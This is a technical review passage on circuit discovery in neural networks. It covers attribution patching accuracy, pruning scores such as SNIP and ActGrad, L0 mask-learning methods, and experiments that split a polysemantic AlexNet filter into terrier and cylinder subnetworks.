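In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show that gradient estimates can be far off in language models. They study attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a unit's activation with its value on another input by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. ActGrad is the special case where the new value is zero. Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with measured effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five units with the largest measured effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the measured effects.

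Such errors can change a ranking. In GPT-2, the estimated effect of one attention head (a unit that moves information between words) was less than a quarter of the measured effect. This dropped the head from 7th place to 27th, so a circuit built from the top 20 heads would have left it out.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear operations in later layers and correct it by adding a second-order term to the Taylor expansion. On one task this reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On another it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. The correction probably wouldn't help with the AlexNet filters, because in a piecewise linear network the second-order term is zero almost everywhere and the error comes from neurons that switch on or off.

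Measuring the effects avoids the approximation. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, set one channel to zero in an image classifier and record how far the activation of each unit in the next layer drops. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the next layer and $a_i^{(c)}$ is its activation with channel $c$ silenced, the score of the connection from $c$ to $i$ is

$$S_{c \to i} = \frac{\max\left(0, \; a_i - a_i^{(c)}\right)}{\sum_{i'} \max\left(0, \; a_{i'} - a_{i'}^{(c)}\right)}.$$

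For the four-connection neuron with a bias of −2, silencing the first input on the dog picture gives the correct drop of 1.9. One run also measures a channel's effect on every unit in the next layer, so the number of runs depends on the number of channels, not the much larger number of kernels.

The formula has two drawbacks for ranking the inputs of one target neuron. It replaces negative values with zero, so it discards connections that suppress the target. It also divides by the channel's total effect on the next layer, so a channel that slightly affects only the target scores 1, while a channel that strongly affects the target and a hundred other units may score 0.01. The drop before this division is a better basis for comparing inputs.

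Kwon and colleagues use the scores to build circuits forward from a unit that responds strongly to an image. To add a connection, they require both a large drop and overlap between the images that most activate the two units, measured as the share of the source's top images that are also among the target's. The overlap requirement could be a problem for polysemantic neurons. If half of a target's top images are terriers and half are cylinders, a unit that detects only terriers can reach an overlap of at most 50% when both lists have the same length. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold can remove valid connections for this reason, and they require only above-average overlap.

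When Kwon and colleagues silenced all the units in the circuits for an image, ResNet-50's average output score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Silencing the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.7, and silencing the same number outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1, so the circuits contain units that matter. But when they removed or restored individual connections in order of score, an existing gradient-based method did slightly better than measured effects at picking out the ones that affect the output, perhaps because it builds a single circuit tied to the class. Measured effects also share a weakness with SNIP and ActGrad, because Kwon and colleagues silence only one channel at a time.

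Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) combine estimates with measurements in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They estimate the effect of every unit, then measure a sample that covers both high and low estimates. They shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error and use their remaining measurements on the units with the highest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer in the language model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the units with the highest estimates.

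The benefit for choosing connections may be smaller, because shifting all unmeasured estimates by the same amount changes their order only when some are positive and others negative. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate estimates for single units don't guarantee that a circuit of those units will work.

### The scores compared on whole filters

Hamblin and colleagues tested complete circuits in AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and in the version of AlexNet they had trained further with a penalty on kernels. In each network they picked 60 random filters, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last. They skipped the first two layers because they wanted circuits with several layers of structure.

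For each filter, they computed the scores on the 2,000 random photographs, using the sum of the absolute values in the filter's activation map as the target $f$. They then extracted circuits at 13 sizes, ranging from 99% to 0.1% of the upstream kernels, and judged each circuit by its absolute correlation with the original filter. Magnitude pruning and random pruning served as baselines.

SNIP, ActGrad and FORCE performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead at some sizes in some networks. All three beat magnitude in every network. Recomputing the scores in rounds brought no clear gain, although it had made a large difference for de Jorge and colleagues. Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad for the rest of their experiments.

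Magnitude did worse than the gradient scores even on the AlexNet trained with a penalty, which should have been its best case. After 50 epochs of this extra training, every kernel in the first convolutional layer and between 54% and 82% of the kernels in the second to fifth were still above a small threshold. ImageNet accuracy fell from 56.55% to 53.03%. The surviving kernels were presumably useful for classification. Hamblin and colleagues take magnitude's worse performance as evidence that any one filter needs only some of the kernels that the whole network needs.

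The absolute value of the correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores scale and sign. A circuit has a perfect correlation even if its activations are all a tenth of the originals, or the originals with their signs reversed. Hamblin and colleagues argue that the original activations are easy to recover from such a circuit. They also computed the scores and the correlations on the same photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how well the circuits work on new images.

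Hamblin and colleagues plot medians over 60 filters, which hide large differences between filters. They also extracted ActGrad circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of both AlexNets. In the version trained with the penalty, every filter's response still had a correlation above 0.99 with its original response when half its kernels were kept. From about 20% downwards, the filters differed more and more, with some quickly losing their original response and others keeping it even at 0.1%. No single fraction is therefore right for all filters, and a very small circuit for one filter is little evidence that the others have one.

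### What goes wrong in practice

Gradient scores tend to be higher in layers with few connections. Tanaka et al. (2020) proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that, for each hidden neuron in a ReLU network, the weight-times-gradient scores of the incoming connections and bias have the same sum as the scores of the outgoing connections.

For example, suppose the four-connection neuron's bias is back at zero, its input is the dog, and it feeds a target through one connection with a weight of 2. The outgoing connection scores 2 × 3.9 = 7.8. The incoming scores double to 6.0, 0, 1.0 and 0.8, which also add up to 7.8.

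In a simple network without biases, every layer has the same total score. A layer with 100,000 connections then has an average score 100 times lower than one with 1,000, so pruning by a single ranking of all connections removes most of the large layer first and may remove all of it. The totals are exactly equal only when the scores keep their signs, but Tanaka and colleagues found that SNIP's absolute scores follow a similar pattern.

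Hamblin and colleagues saw this kind of imbalance in 20 circuits that each kept 10% of the kernels. The circuits contained almost every kernel in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, which has few kernels because its input has only three colour channels. To correct this, they rescaled each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1, and the circuits then kept 35% to 60% of the first layer. Rescaling preserved some filters better and others worse. Some filters may need most of the first layer, in which case the imbalance isn't a fault.

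**Dead ends.** A ranking does not check whether the kernels it keeps still connect to one another, so it may keep a kernel that feeds a channel with no remaining path to the target. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, give the example of a network with 21 connections that loses 11. Five of the remaining ten are dead ends, so the working fraction is 5/21 (24%), not 10/21 (48%). The gap can be much larger. When Vysogorets and Kempe kept a random 1% of the connections in a small image classifier, only about 0.1% still influenced the output.

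Pruning in rounds removes most dead ends automatically. If a connection no longer influences the target, its gradient and therefore its score are zero, so the next round removes it. Vysogorets and Kempe found almost no dead ends after Iterative SNIP. One-shot scores such as ActGrad leave dead ends in place. Hamblin and colleagues delete them afterwards, which makes the circuit smaller without changing what it computes. A fair comparison of methods should count only the connections that still influence the target.

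**Leftover biases.** A filter that has lost all its kernels still has a bias, so it can keep sending a constant signal to the next layer. A circuit diagram that leaves out this filter doesn't quite match the circuit the researcher tested. Hamblin and colleagues remove such biases in the circuits they draw. Removing them made a difference only when fewer than 10% of the kernels remained, and the difference was usually small. In some cases the circuit matched the original filter better without the biases.

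**Lost connections to the target.** A very small circuit may have no unbroken path from the image to the target, in which case the target's activation is the same for every image. Hamblin and colleagues measured how often this happened to ActGrad circuits in the AlexNet trained with the penalty.

| Kernels kept | Circuits with no path to the target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.1% | 80.7% |

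They gave these circuits a correlation of 0. A low correlation at the smallest sizes may therefore mean that the ranking broke the last path, even if a different set of the same number of kernels would have worked. The circuit with 13 of 12,864 kernels is about as small as the circuits in the last row, so it is an unusually favourable case.

SNIP, ActGrad and FORCE all depend on which images the researcher uses. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that adding or replacing a few images of the same concept can change a circuit unpredictably. They build circuits on many random subsets of the images and keep only the parts that nearly every subset selects.

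This procedure comes with a guarantee. If each run drops every image with probability $p$, and a part must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, then with high confidence the decision to include it stays the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of images, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5, but each run uses only about a tenth of the images. That is around 30 from a set of 300 crops and very few from a small cluster.

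Anani and colleagues ranked the units that matter for recognising a class, rather than the kernels that feed one neuron. Their circuits had up to 41% fewer units than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate on photographs unlike those used to find the circuits. Some of the parts they dropped responded to incidental features of the photographs, such as a bird in pictures of crocodiles. A set of terrier crops may contain similar incidental features, and a score computed on those crops would not distinguish them from the terriers.

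## Learning a sparse mask with an L0 penalty

Pruning scores rate each connection separately, so they fail when connections cancel out. Suppose three connections contribute +5, −5 and +1 to a neuron, so its activation is 1. SNIP scores them 5, 5 and 1. Keeping the top two gives an activation of 0, and keeping one of those two gives 5 or 0. Pruning in rounds doesn't help, because the neuron adds up its inputs and removing one connection leaves the other scores the same. The best small subnetwork is the third connection alone, which gives the original activation of 1.

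A method that compares whole subnetworks can find this answer. It looks for the mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^d} \; L(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j,$$

where $\theta$ holds the $d$ frozen weights, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, and $L$ is the objective, such as the difference from the original activation. The second term is the L0 penalty. Its weight $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one connection. In the example, keeping everything costs $3\lambda$, keeping the third connection costs $\lambda$, and keeping nothing costs 1 because the activation is then wrong by 1. The third connection alone is the best choice for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the empty mask wins.

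The same freedom allows solutions that have little to do with how the full network works. If a contrastive objective rewards high activation on these inputs, deleting only the −5 connection raises the neuron's activation from 1 to 6. The full network never responds this strongly to these inputs, even though every remaining weight has its trained value. A preservation objective rules this out for the images used, but among thousands of connections, the contributions of many unrelated sets still happen to add up to the right total.

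Learning a mask can produce high accuracy even in a network with random weights. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) learned masks for HuBERT, a network that processes speech, and for a copy with random weights and a random output layer. With only its mask trained, the random copy identified which of 15 vowels a speaker had used in 77.3% of test recordings, against about 7% for guessing. The trained network with a learned mask reached 89.2%, so training clearly matters, but a high score for a learned mask means little without a random network for comparison.

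### Why the penalty has no useful gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it affects the loss, but a mask entry is either 0 or 1, so it can't change by a small amount. The problem remains if we give each connection an adjustable mask parameter $s$ and set the entry to 1 when $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Lowering $s$ from 0.3 to 0.2 changes neither the subnetwork nor the penalty, so the gradient is zero. At $s = 0$ the mask entry jumps, and the gradient doesn't exist.

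The L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, does have a gradient. But it also shrinks the weights that survive, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*. This breaks the rule that each weight in a frozen network either keeps its trained value or becomes zero.

Allowing mask entries between 0 and 1 causes a similar problem. In the example above, the way to reach an activation of 1 with the smallest penalty is then to keep 20% of the first connection, which gives a penalty of $0.2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. Rounding this entry to make the mask binary changes the activation to 0 if it is rounded down, or 5 if it is rounded up. A practical method therefore needs mask values that have gradients during training but end up at 0 or 1.

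With such a method, the gradient for each mask entry is the SNIP score without the absolute value, computed for the objective instead of the activation. Mask learning keeps the sign, so it distinguishes connections that improve the objective from those that worsen it. It also recomputes the gradient in the current subnetwork at every step.

### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues make the mask random. If each connection is present with some probability, the expected number of connections changes smoothly with those probabilities, even though any single mask doesn't. To draw a mask value $z$, they use a parameter $\log\alpha$ for each connection and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

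$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how closely the values cluster near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches the range, usually to between $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, and the third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Without the stretching and clipping, $z$ could come close to 0 but never reach it.

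For example, with $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.012$. Stretching turns this into −0.085, and clipping makes it 0. A draw of $u = 0.7$ gives $s = 0.845$ and a final value of 0.91. About 23% of draws give exactly 0, another 23% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between.

The penalty is the sum, over all connections, of the probability that the mask value isn't zero:

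$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

This has an ordinary gradient with respect to $\log\alpha$. The objective does too, because the randomness comes only from $u$ and the rest of the calculation is smooth apart from the clipping.

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use

$$\hat{z} = \min(1, \max(0, \sigma(\log\alpha)(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)).$$

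The formula doesn't always give a binary value. For example, $\log\alpha = 0$ gives 0.5, so the mask must still be rounded to get an exact subnetwork. The final mask can also differ from the masks used in training. At $\log\alpha = -2.4$ the formula deletes the connection, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the connection was present in about 23% of the training draws.

### Gumbel-sigmoid masks

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, a method for finding subnetworks in language models with frozen weights. It uses a similar random sigmoid but rounds the result immediately. With a parameter $l$ for each connection, a temperature $\tau$ and two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1,

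$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right), \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The noise has the same distribution as $\log u - \log(1-u)$ in the hard concrete formula. The main difference is that DiscoGP then converts $s$ to a binary mask value $m$, so every subnetwork it tries is binary. To get a gradient, it uses a straight-through estimator, which runs the network with $m$ but computes the gradient as if the mask value had been $s$. This gradient is biased, meaning its average over many draws differs from the true gradient.

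The probability that $m = 1$ is exactly $\sigma(l)$ at any temperature, so penalizing the average of $\sigma(l)$ penalizes the expected fraction of connections kept. But the single fixed mask that replaces the random masks can keep a different fraction. If 100 connections have $l = -1$, a typical training mask includes about 27 of them, because $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, while a final mask that keeps only connections with positive $l$ includes none.

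### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, remove the randomness. Their mask value is a sigmoid that becomes steeper during training:

$$m = \sigma(\beta_t s), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_T^{\,t/T}$$

Here $s$ is the mask parameter, $\beta_t$ is the steepness at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. (The steepness multiplies $s$, whereas the temperature in the hard concrete formula is a divisor.) The steepness starts at 1, where the mask values are soft and easy to adjust. As it rises, the mask values for positive parameters move towards 1 and those for negative parameters towards 0. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask values.

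The gradient of the mask value with respect to $s$ is $\beta_t m(1-m)$. At a steepness of 200, this is 50 for $s = 0$, about 0.009 for $s = 0.05$, and less than a millionth for $s = 0.1$. Late in training, only parameters very close to zero can still switch a connection on or off, and the others are effectively fixed. Raising the steepness too quickly therefore fixes which connections are kept before the optimiser has had time to compare them.

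Some parameters may still be close to zero at the end of training. A parameter of −0.01 at steepness 200 gives $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, so the connection still passes about 12% of its signal. If 100 such connections would each contribute +1 at full strength, together they add about 12 to the neuron's activation, and rounding them to zero removes that contribution. A subnetwork that works before rounding can therefore fail afterwards, and its connection count is meaningful only after rounding. Savarese and colleagues guarantee a binary mask by keeping exactly the connections with positive $s$. They also found that a final steepness of 500 made the masks binary to within numerical precision.

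### A step function with a substitute gradient

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use the step function itself. They run the network with a mask of zeros and ones and, when computing the gradient, replace the step function's slope with that of a sigmoid:

$$z = H(s), \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial s} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right)\left(1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

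$H$ is the step function and $\tau$ is a temperature. The mask has no noise and is already binary, so rounding changes nothing. But the gradient is biased, because it is computed from a smooth function that the network never uses.

Gao and colleagues keep each mask parameter between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the substitute slope then stays between 0.20 and 0.25, so parameters don't get stuck the way they can in continuous sparsification. A deleted unit still receives a gradient and can return later, much as FORCE can restore a connection.

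### Noise, bias and rounding compared

| Method | Mask values in training | Noise | Gradient | Possible gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 0, 1 or between | Yes | Unbiased for the noisy, soft mask | Random masks become one fixed mask |
| Gumbel-sigmoid with straight-through | 0 or 1 | Yes | Biased | Random masks become one fixed mask |
| Continuous sparsification | Between 0 and 1 | No | Exact for the soft mask | Partial connections become 0 or 1 |
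| Step function | 0 or 1 | No | Biased | None |

One can also estimate the gradient for random binary masks without bias. *Active Data Acquisition with Side Information via Discrete Diffusion Priors* (2026) does this for masks over image pixels, using an estimator called DisARM. DisARM draws masks in pairs from opposite random numbers and compares the resulting losses, so it needs no gradient through the network. However, estimators that rely only on loss values tend to be noisy, and Louizos and colleagues avoided an older one, REINFORCE, for this reason.

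Hard concrete has done worse than the alternatives in most direct comparisons. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran thousands of experiments on two large tasks and found that hard concrete performed inconsistently, while simple magnitude pruning did as well or better. In Savarese and colleagues' tests on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, continuous sparsification could remove 94.4% of the weights while staying within two percentage points of the original accuracy, but hard concrete could remove only 13.6%. Hard concrete's final masks performed so badly at high levels of pruning that Savarese and colleagues drew several random masks and kept the best, which improved its results a great deal. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete for finding circuits and couldn't match the results they got with their step function.

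The first two comparisons trained the weights as well as the masks, so they are only indirect evidence about frozen networks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, because they froze the weights and learned only the masks. They removed 20% of the attention heads and hidden units of the language model LLaMA-7B and measured its average accuracy on a set of standard tests.

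| Mask | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, no mask | 65.96% |
| Hard concrete | 59.95% |
| Hard concrete without noise | 61.74% |
| The same, with mask values allowed above 1 | 63.92% |
| Huang and colleagues' full method | 64.13% |

Removing the noise gained 1.8 points, but this version also added a term that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, which may account for some of the gain. On DeepSeekMoE-16B, the same change gained only 0.07 points. The largest improvement on LLaMA-7B came from letting the mask strengthen connections as well as remove them. That is useful for making a model smaller, but not allowed when the aim is to find a subnetwork of the original, because a mask value of 1.5 gives a connection a weight that training never produced.

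The evidence therefore favours deterministic masks, though not overwhelmingly, and random masks remain common. *ConSA* (2026) uses hard concrete to decide which attention heads in a language model can be limited to a shorter stretch of text, and Wei and colleagues use Gumbel-sigmoid masks. For a single neuron, a deterministic mask has the practical advantage that the same starting point and data give the same subnetwork.

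### The procedure

Anand and colleagues use continuous sparsification to isolate a concept in an AlexNet filter. Their paper leaves a few steps unspecified, but the procedure is as follows.

1. **Freeze the network.** Fix all weights and biases, so that only the mask can change.

2. **Add the mask parameters.** Anand and colleagues give every weight its own parameter. The starting value matters more than one might expect. At a steepness of 1, a parameter of 0 gives a mask value of 0.5, which halves every weight. In a ReLU network with five layers and no biases, this reduces the activation to 1/32 of its original value. Savarese and colleagues could start near this point because their weights could adapt, but frozen weights can't. *ConSA* starts its hard concrete parameters at 5, so that every mask value begins close to 1 and the optimiser departs from the original model only when that helps.

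3. **Choose the objective.** Anand and colleagues use binary cross-entropy on cluster membership. If $y$ is 1 for images in the chosen cluster and 0 for the others, and $p$ is the neuron's response expressed as a probability, the loss for one image is

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

If a neuron gives $p = 0.9$, its loss is 0.11 for a dog and 2.30 for stripes. A sigmoid usually converts the activation into a probability. It has to use the value before the ReLU, because an activation that is never negative always gives a probability of at least 0.5. For a preservation objective, the loss is instead the difference between the neuron's original and current activations on the concept's images.

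4. **Add the penalty.** Anand and colleagues use the sum of the mask values, which equals the L0 count once every value is 0 or 1. The sum grows with the number of connections, so $\lambda$ has to shrink to match. With 12,864 kernels and starting mask values of 0.5, the sum is 6,432. A penalty weight of 0.001 would then make the penalty about nine times as large as the cross-entropy of a neuron that only guesses. Yu and colleagues avoid this by penalising the average instead.

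5. **Train and anneal.** Anand and colleagues train the mask by gradient descent with momentum and raise the steepness from 1 to 200. After each of $n$ passes through the data (epochs), they multiply it by $200^{1/(n-1)}$. With ten epochs, the steepness would be 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.8, 10.5, 19, 34, 62, 111 and finally 200. Half of the epochs would pass before it reached 11, which leaves time to compare connections while the mask is still soft.

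6. **Round.** Keep the connections with positive parameters and delete the rest. The difference in performance before and after is known as the discretisation gap. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026), which trains networks made of logic gates, reduced this gap by rounding layers one after another during training, so that the remaining layers could adjust. Rounding every layer early gave lower final accuracy, probably because it left too little room to learn.

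7. **Measure again.** Run the rounded subnetwork on images that played no part in training the mask, from the chosen cluster and from the others. Count only connections that still have a path to the neuron.

Anand and colleagues don't report the penalty weight, the starting values, the number of epochs or how they rounded the masks, so nobody can reproduce their subnetworks exactly from the paper.

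Repeating the procedure from different starting points is also worthwhile, because gradient descent doesn't try every mask. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) learned masks with eight entries, each −1, 0 or 1, to represent logical operations. Gradient descent with annealing reached an average accuracy of 76%, while trying all 6,561 possible masks found a perfect one for every operation. A mask for a real filter has thousands or millions of entries, so nobody can check whether the learned one is the best.

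A perfect score also doesn't mean that the mask is unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence. They learned one mask with DiscoGP, then another with an extra penalty for reusing the first mask's connections. The masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both subnetworks did the task perfectly. Running the method once would not have revealed the other subnetwork.

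### Penalty weight or target size

A connection survives, roughly, if removing it would worsen the objective by more than the penalty weight $\lambda$. This lets the size of the subnetwork depend on the filter, which is an advantage because some filters need many more kernels than others. But the researcher can't tell in advance how large the subnetwork will be. If $\lambda$ is too high, the optimiser may delete every connection, after which the network can't learn any further. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks with hard concrete masks, and they stopped the penalty from falling below a fixed minimum.

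In continuous sparsification, the starting value of the mask parameters can control sparsity better than the penalty weight. Savarese and colleagues found that varying the penalty weight between 0 and $10^{-8}$ had little effect on how many weights remained, while varying the starting value between −0.3 and 0.3 had a strong and consistent effect. They suggest searching over starting values to reach a desired size, which takes several runs. The networks' weights were being trained too in these experiments, and a larger penalty weight would presumably have had more effect.

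A fixed target makes the size part of the objective. If $r$ is the desired fraction kept and $\hat{r}$ is the current one, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_1(\hat{r} - r) + \lambda_2(\hat{r} - r)^2,$$

and the training procedure adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ until the subnetwork has the right size. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Dense LLMs via L0-regularized Mixture-of-Experts*, use this penalty with hard concrete masks. They start with a target of 100% and lower it gradually, which keeps training stable. Huang and colleagues came within one percentage point of their target in every experiment.

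Gao and colleagues instead fix the loss that the subnetwork must reach. They train with a penalty weight, then search for the number of units at which the subnetwork just reaches that loss, because the number that comes out of training is sometimes far off. Tuning takes 256 training runs for each combination of model and task.

A fixed target size is convenient for comparisons with pruning scores, which are only fair between subnetworks of equal size. To find out how many connections a concept needs, it makes more sense to fix the quality and compare the sizes. In both cases, several runs at different sizes are more informative than one, since a single subnetwork doesn't show how close it is to the point where the response breaks down.

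### Masking weights, kernels or whole units

The formulas work for any unit of masking. Researchers mask a group of weights as one unit by giving it a single mask parameter. Louizos and colleagues do this for whole neurons and filters, and multiply each group's penalty by the number of weights in it.

A mask over individual weights gives the optimiser the most freedom, but the small fraction of weights it keeps may be spread across a large fraction of the kernels. The mask removes a 3×3 kernel only if it removes all nine weights. If a mask kept a random 5% of the weights, 37% of 3×3 kernels would keep at least one weight, as would 72% of 5×5 kernels. A learned mask isn't random, so the real figures will differ, but a subnetwork with 5% of the weights can still have a crowded circuit diagram.

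Masking individual weights can also change what a kernel detects. For example, if a kernel finds edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour and the mask deletes the negative weight, the kernel responds to brightness instead. The remaining weight keeps its trained value, but the full network has no brightness detector there. Masking whole kernels avoids this problem because each kernel either works as before or is removed. Each kernel also corresponds to one line in a circuit diagram. For these reasons, masking kernels is usually better for explaining a filter.

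Masking whole units is coarser still. Deleting a channel removes every kernel that reads from it, so the mask can't keep the channel's effect on one filter and remove its effect on another. This is a drawback when the channel is polysemantic. Gao and colleagues mask units anyway because it takes less computation, but say masking connections would be better.

In transformers, the networks behind most language models, each attention head or layer can read the outputs of all earlier ones through links that have no weights of their own. *CircuitTree* (2026) explains that a mask over weights leaves all of these links in place, and that masking the links doesn't change the weights inside each component. DiscoGP can learn both kinds of mask. This distinction doesn't arise in a convolutional network like AlexNet, since each kernel is both the link between two channels and the set of weights on it.

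## Experiments that split a neuron with pruning scores

A filter may respond to both cats and cars because it detects one feature they share, which people overlook because the two seem so different. Or the network may detect cats and cars through separate computations that meet only at the filter. Olah and colleagues used feature visualizations to reject a shared feature for neuron 4e:55, but those images show only what excites the neuron, not which connections are responsible. Hamblin and colleagues tested the two explanations by pruning.

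Suppose a researcher removes connections while preserving the filter's response to cats. If the filter detects a feature that cats and cars share, the remaining connections must still detect it, so the response to cars should remain too. If the filter computes the two responses separately, the response to cars should disappear, and pruning to preserve the response to cars should remove the response to cats.

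Pruning can also separate two concepts only partially. In the four-connection neuron that illustrated SNIP scores, keeping only the two connections that score highest for the dog preserves 90% of the dog response but also 13% of the stripe response, because one of them contributes to both responses.

### Terriers and metal cylinders

Hamblin and colleagues' main test used conv5:9, the filter that responds to terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines, in the AlexNet they had trained further with a penalty on kernels. They computed ActGrad scores separately for the terrier crops and the cylinder crops. The target $f$ was the highest activation in each map. For each group, they extracted subnetworks at 70 evenly spaced sizes, from 50% of the upstream kernels down to 0.5%.

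They had judged whole-filter circuits by correlation, but correlation needs a range of activations, and these crops all activate the filter strongly. They therefore measured how far the activations moved from their original values, relative to the original mean:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right|}{\sum_{i} f(\theta; x_i)}$$

A deviation of 0 means nothing changed, and a silent filter has a deviation of 1. For the dog subnetwork in the four-connection example, the deviation is 0.10 on the dog and 0.87 on the stripes.

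Both the terrier and the cylinder subnetworks preserved their own group's activations down to small sizes, while the other group's activations degraded earlier in pruning. If cylinders simply needed more connections than terriers, the cylinder activations would have degraded first in both sets of subnetworks. Feature visualizations of the two subnetworks also looked clearly different.

This is good evidence that conv5:9 doesn't rely on a single shared feature. It is weaker evidence of how few kernels each concept needs, because the 70 sizes are about 0.7 percentage points apart. The last step, from 1.2% of the kernels to 0.5%, removes more than half of those remaining.

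Hamblin and colleagues also used the same analysis to split conv5:161, the filter for monkey faces and written text. They write that the method works for many polysemantic filters, but they show results for only these two.

### The random-split control

The terrier subnetworks had an advantage on terriers because terrier crops had determined which kernels to keep. They might do worse on cylinders merely because no cylinder had contributed to their scores. To check this, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the two groups, split the mixture in half at random, and extracted subnetworks for each half.

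These subnetworks were not separable. Each one preserved the half not used for its scores about as well as its own half, and the two shared most of their kernels in every layer. So the earlier separation came from what the images showed, not from computing the scores on different images.

The control doesn't show that the two groups are unrelated. Terriers facing left and terriers facing right might also produce separable subnetworks, and a random split would hide that difference too.

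Hamblin and colleagues' choice of filters also made separation more likely. They looked for filters whose top crops formed distinct clusters in the activations of the whole layer. Every filter in that layer takes its input from the previous layer, so crops that form distinct clusters must also produce different activations in the previous layer. It is therefore unsurprising that the kernels that matter differ somewhat between clusters. But separation wasn't guaranteed, because conv5:9 could have taken input only from channels that both groups activate.

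A single random split also can't show how much the result varies between splits. Anani and colleagues used 1,000 random subsets of the images and kept only the parts of a circuit that were selected for nearly every subset. In their standard setting for images, each subset left out about 60% of the images.

Anani and colleagues reused the same passes through the network, so repeating the procedure 1,000 times took only about 2.4 times as long as running it once. The same shortcut would work for conv5:9 because ActGrad scores add up over images. A researcher could compute each crop's scores once and add up a different selection for every split.

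### Kernel overlap

Hamblin and colleagues also asked how many kernels the terrier and cylinder subnetworks share. They used intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of kernels in the two subnetworks,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

IoU ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. In the four-connection example, the dog subnetwork keeps connections 1 and 3 and the stripe subnetwork keeps 2 and 3. They share one of the three connections that either keeps, so their IoU is 0.33.

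The overlap depends on how much has been pruned, since two subnetworks that each keep nearly everything must be similar. Hamblin and colleagues compared each subnetwork at the smallest size that kept the deviation on its own group below 0.15. They found high overlap in the first layer and much less in later layers. They interpret this to mean that the terrier and cylinder subnetworks share early computations, such as edge detectors, and then diverge.

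That is plausible, but the high overlap in the first layer is weak evidence for it. ActGrad tends to keep almost every kernel in AlexNet's first layer, whatever the filter. If two subnetworks each keep a random fraction $p$ of a layer, they share about $p^2$ of it, and together they cover about $2p - p^2$. The expected IoU is therefore roughly

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p},$$

which is 0.90 when each keeps 95%, 0.33 at 50% and 0.05 at 10%. The divergence in later layers is more informative, because the random-split subnetworks still overlapped heavily there. The random-split subnetworks were probably somewhat larger, since each had to preserve both concepts, but chance overlap at small sizes is too low for this to explain much of the difference.

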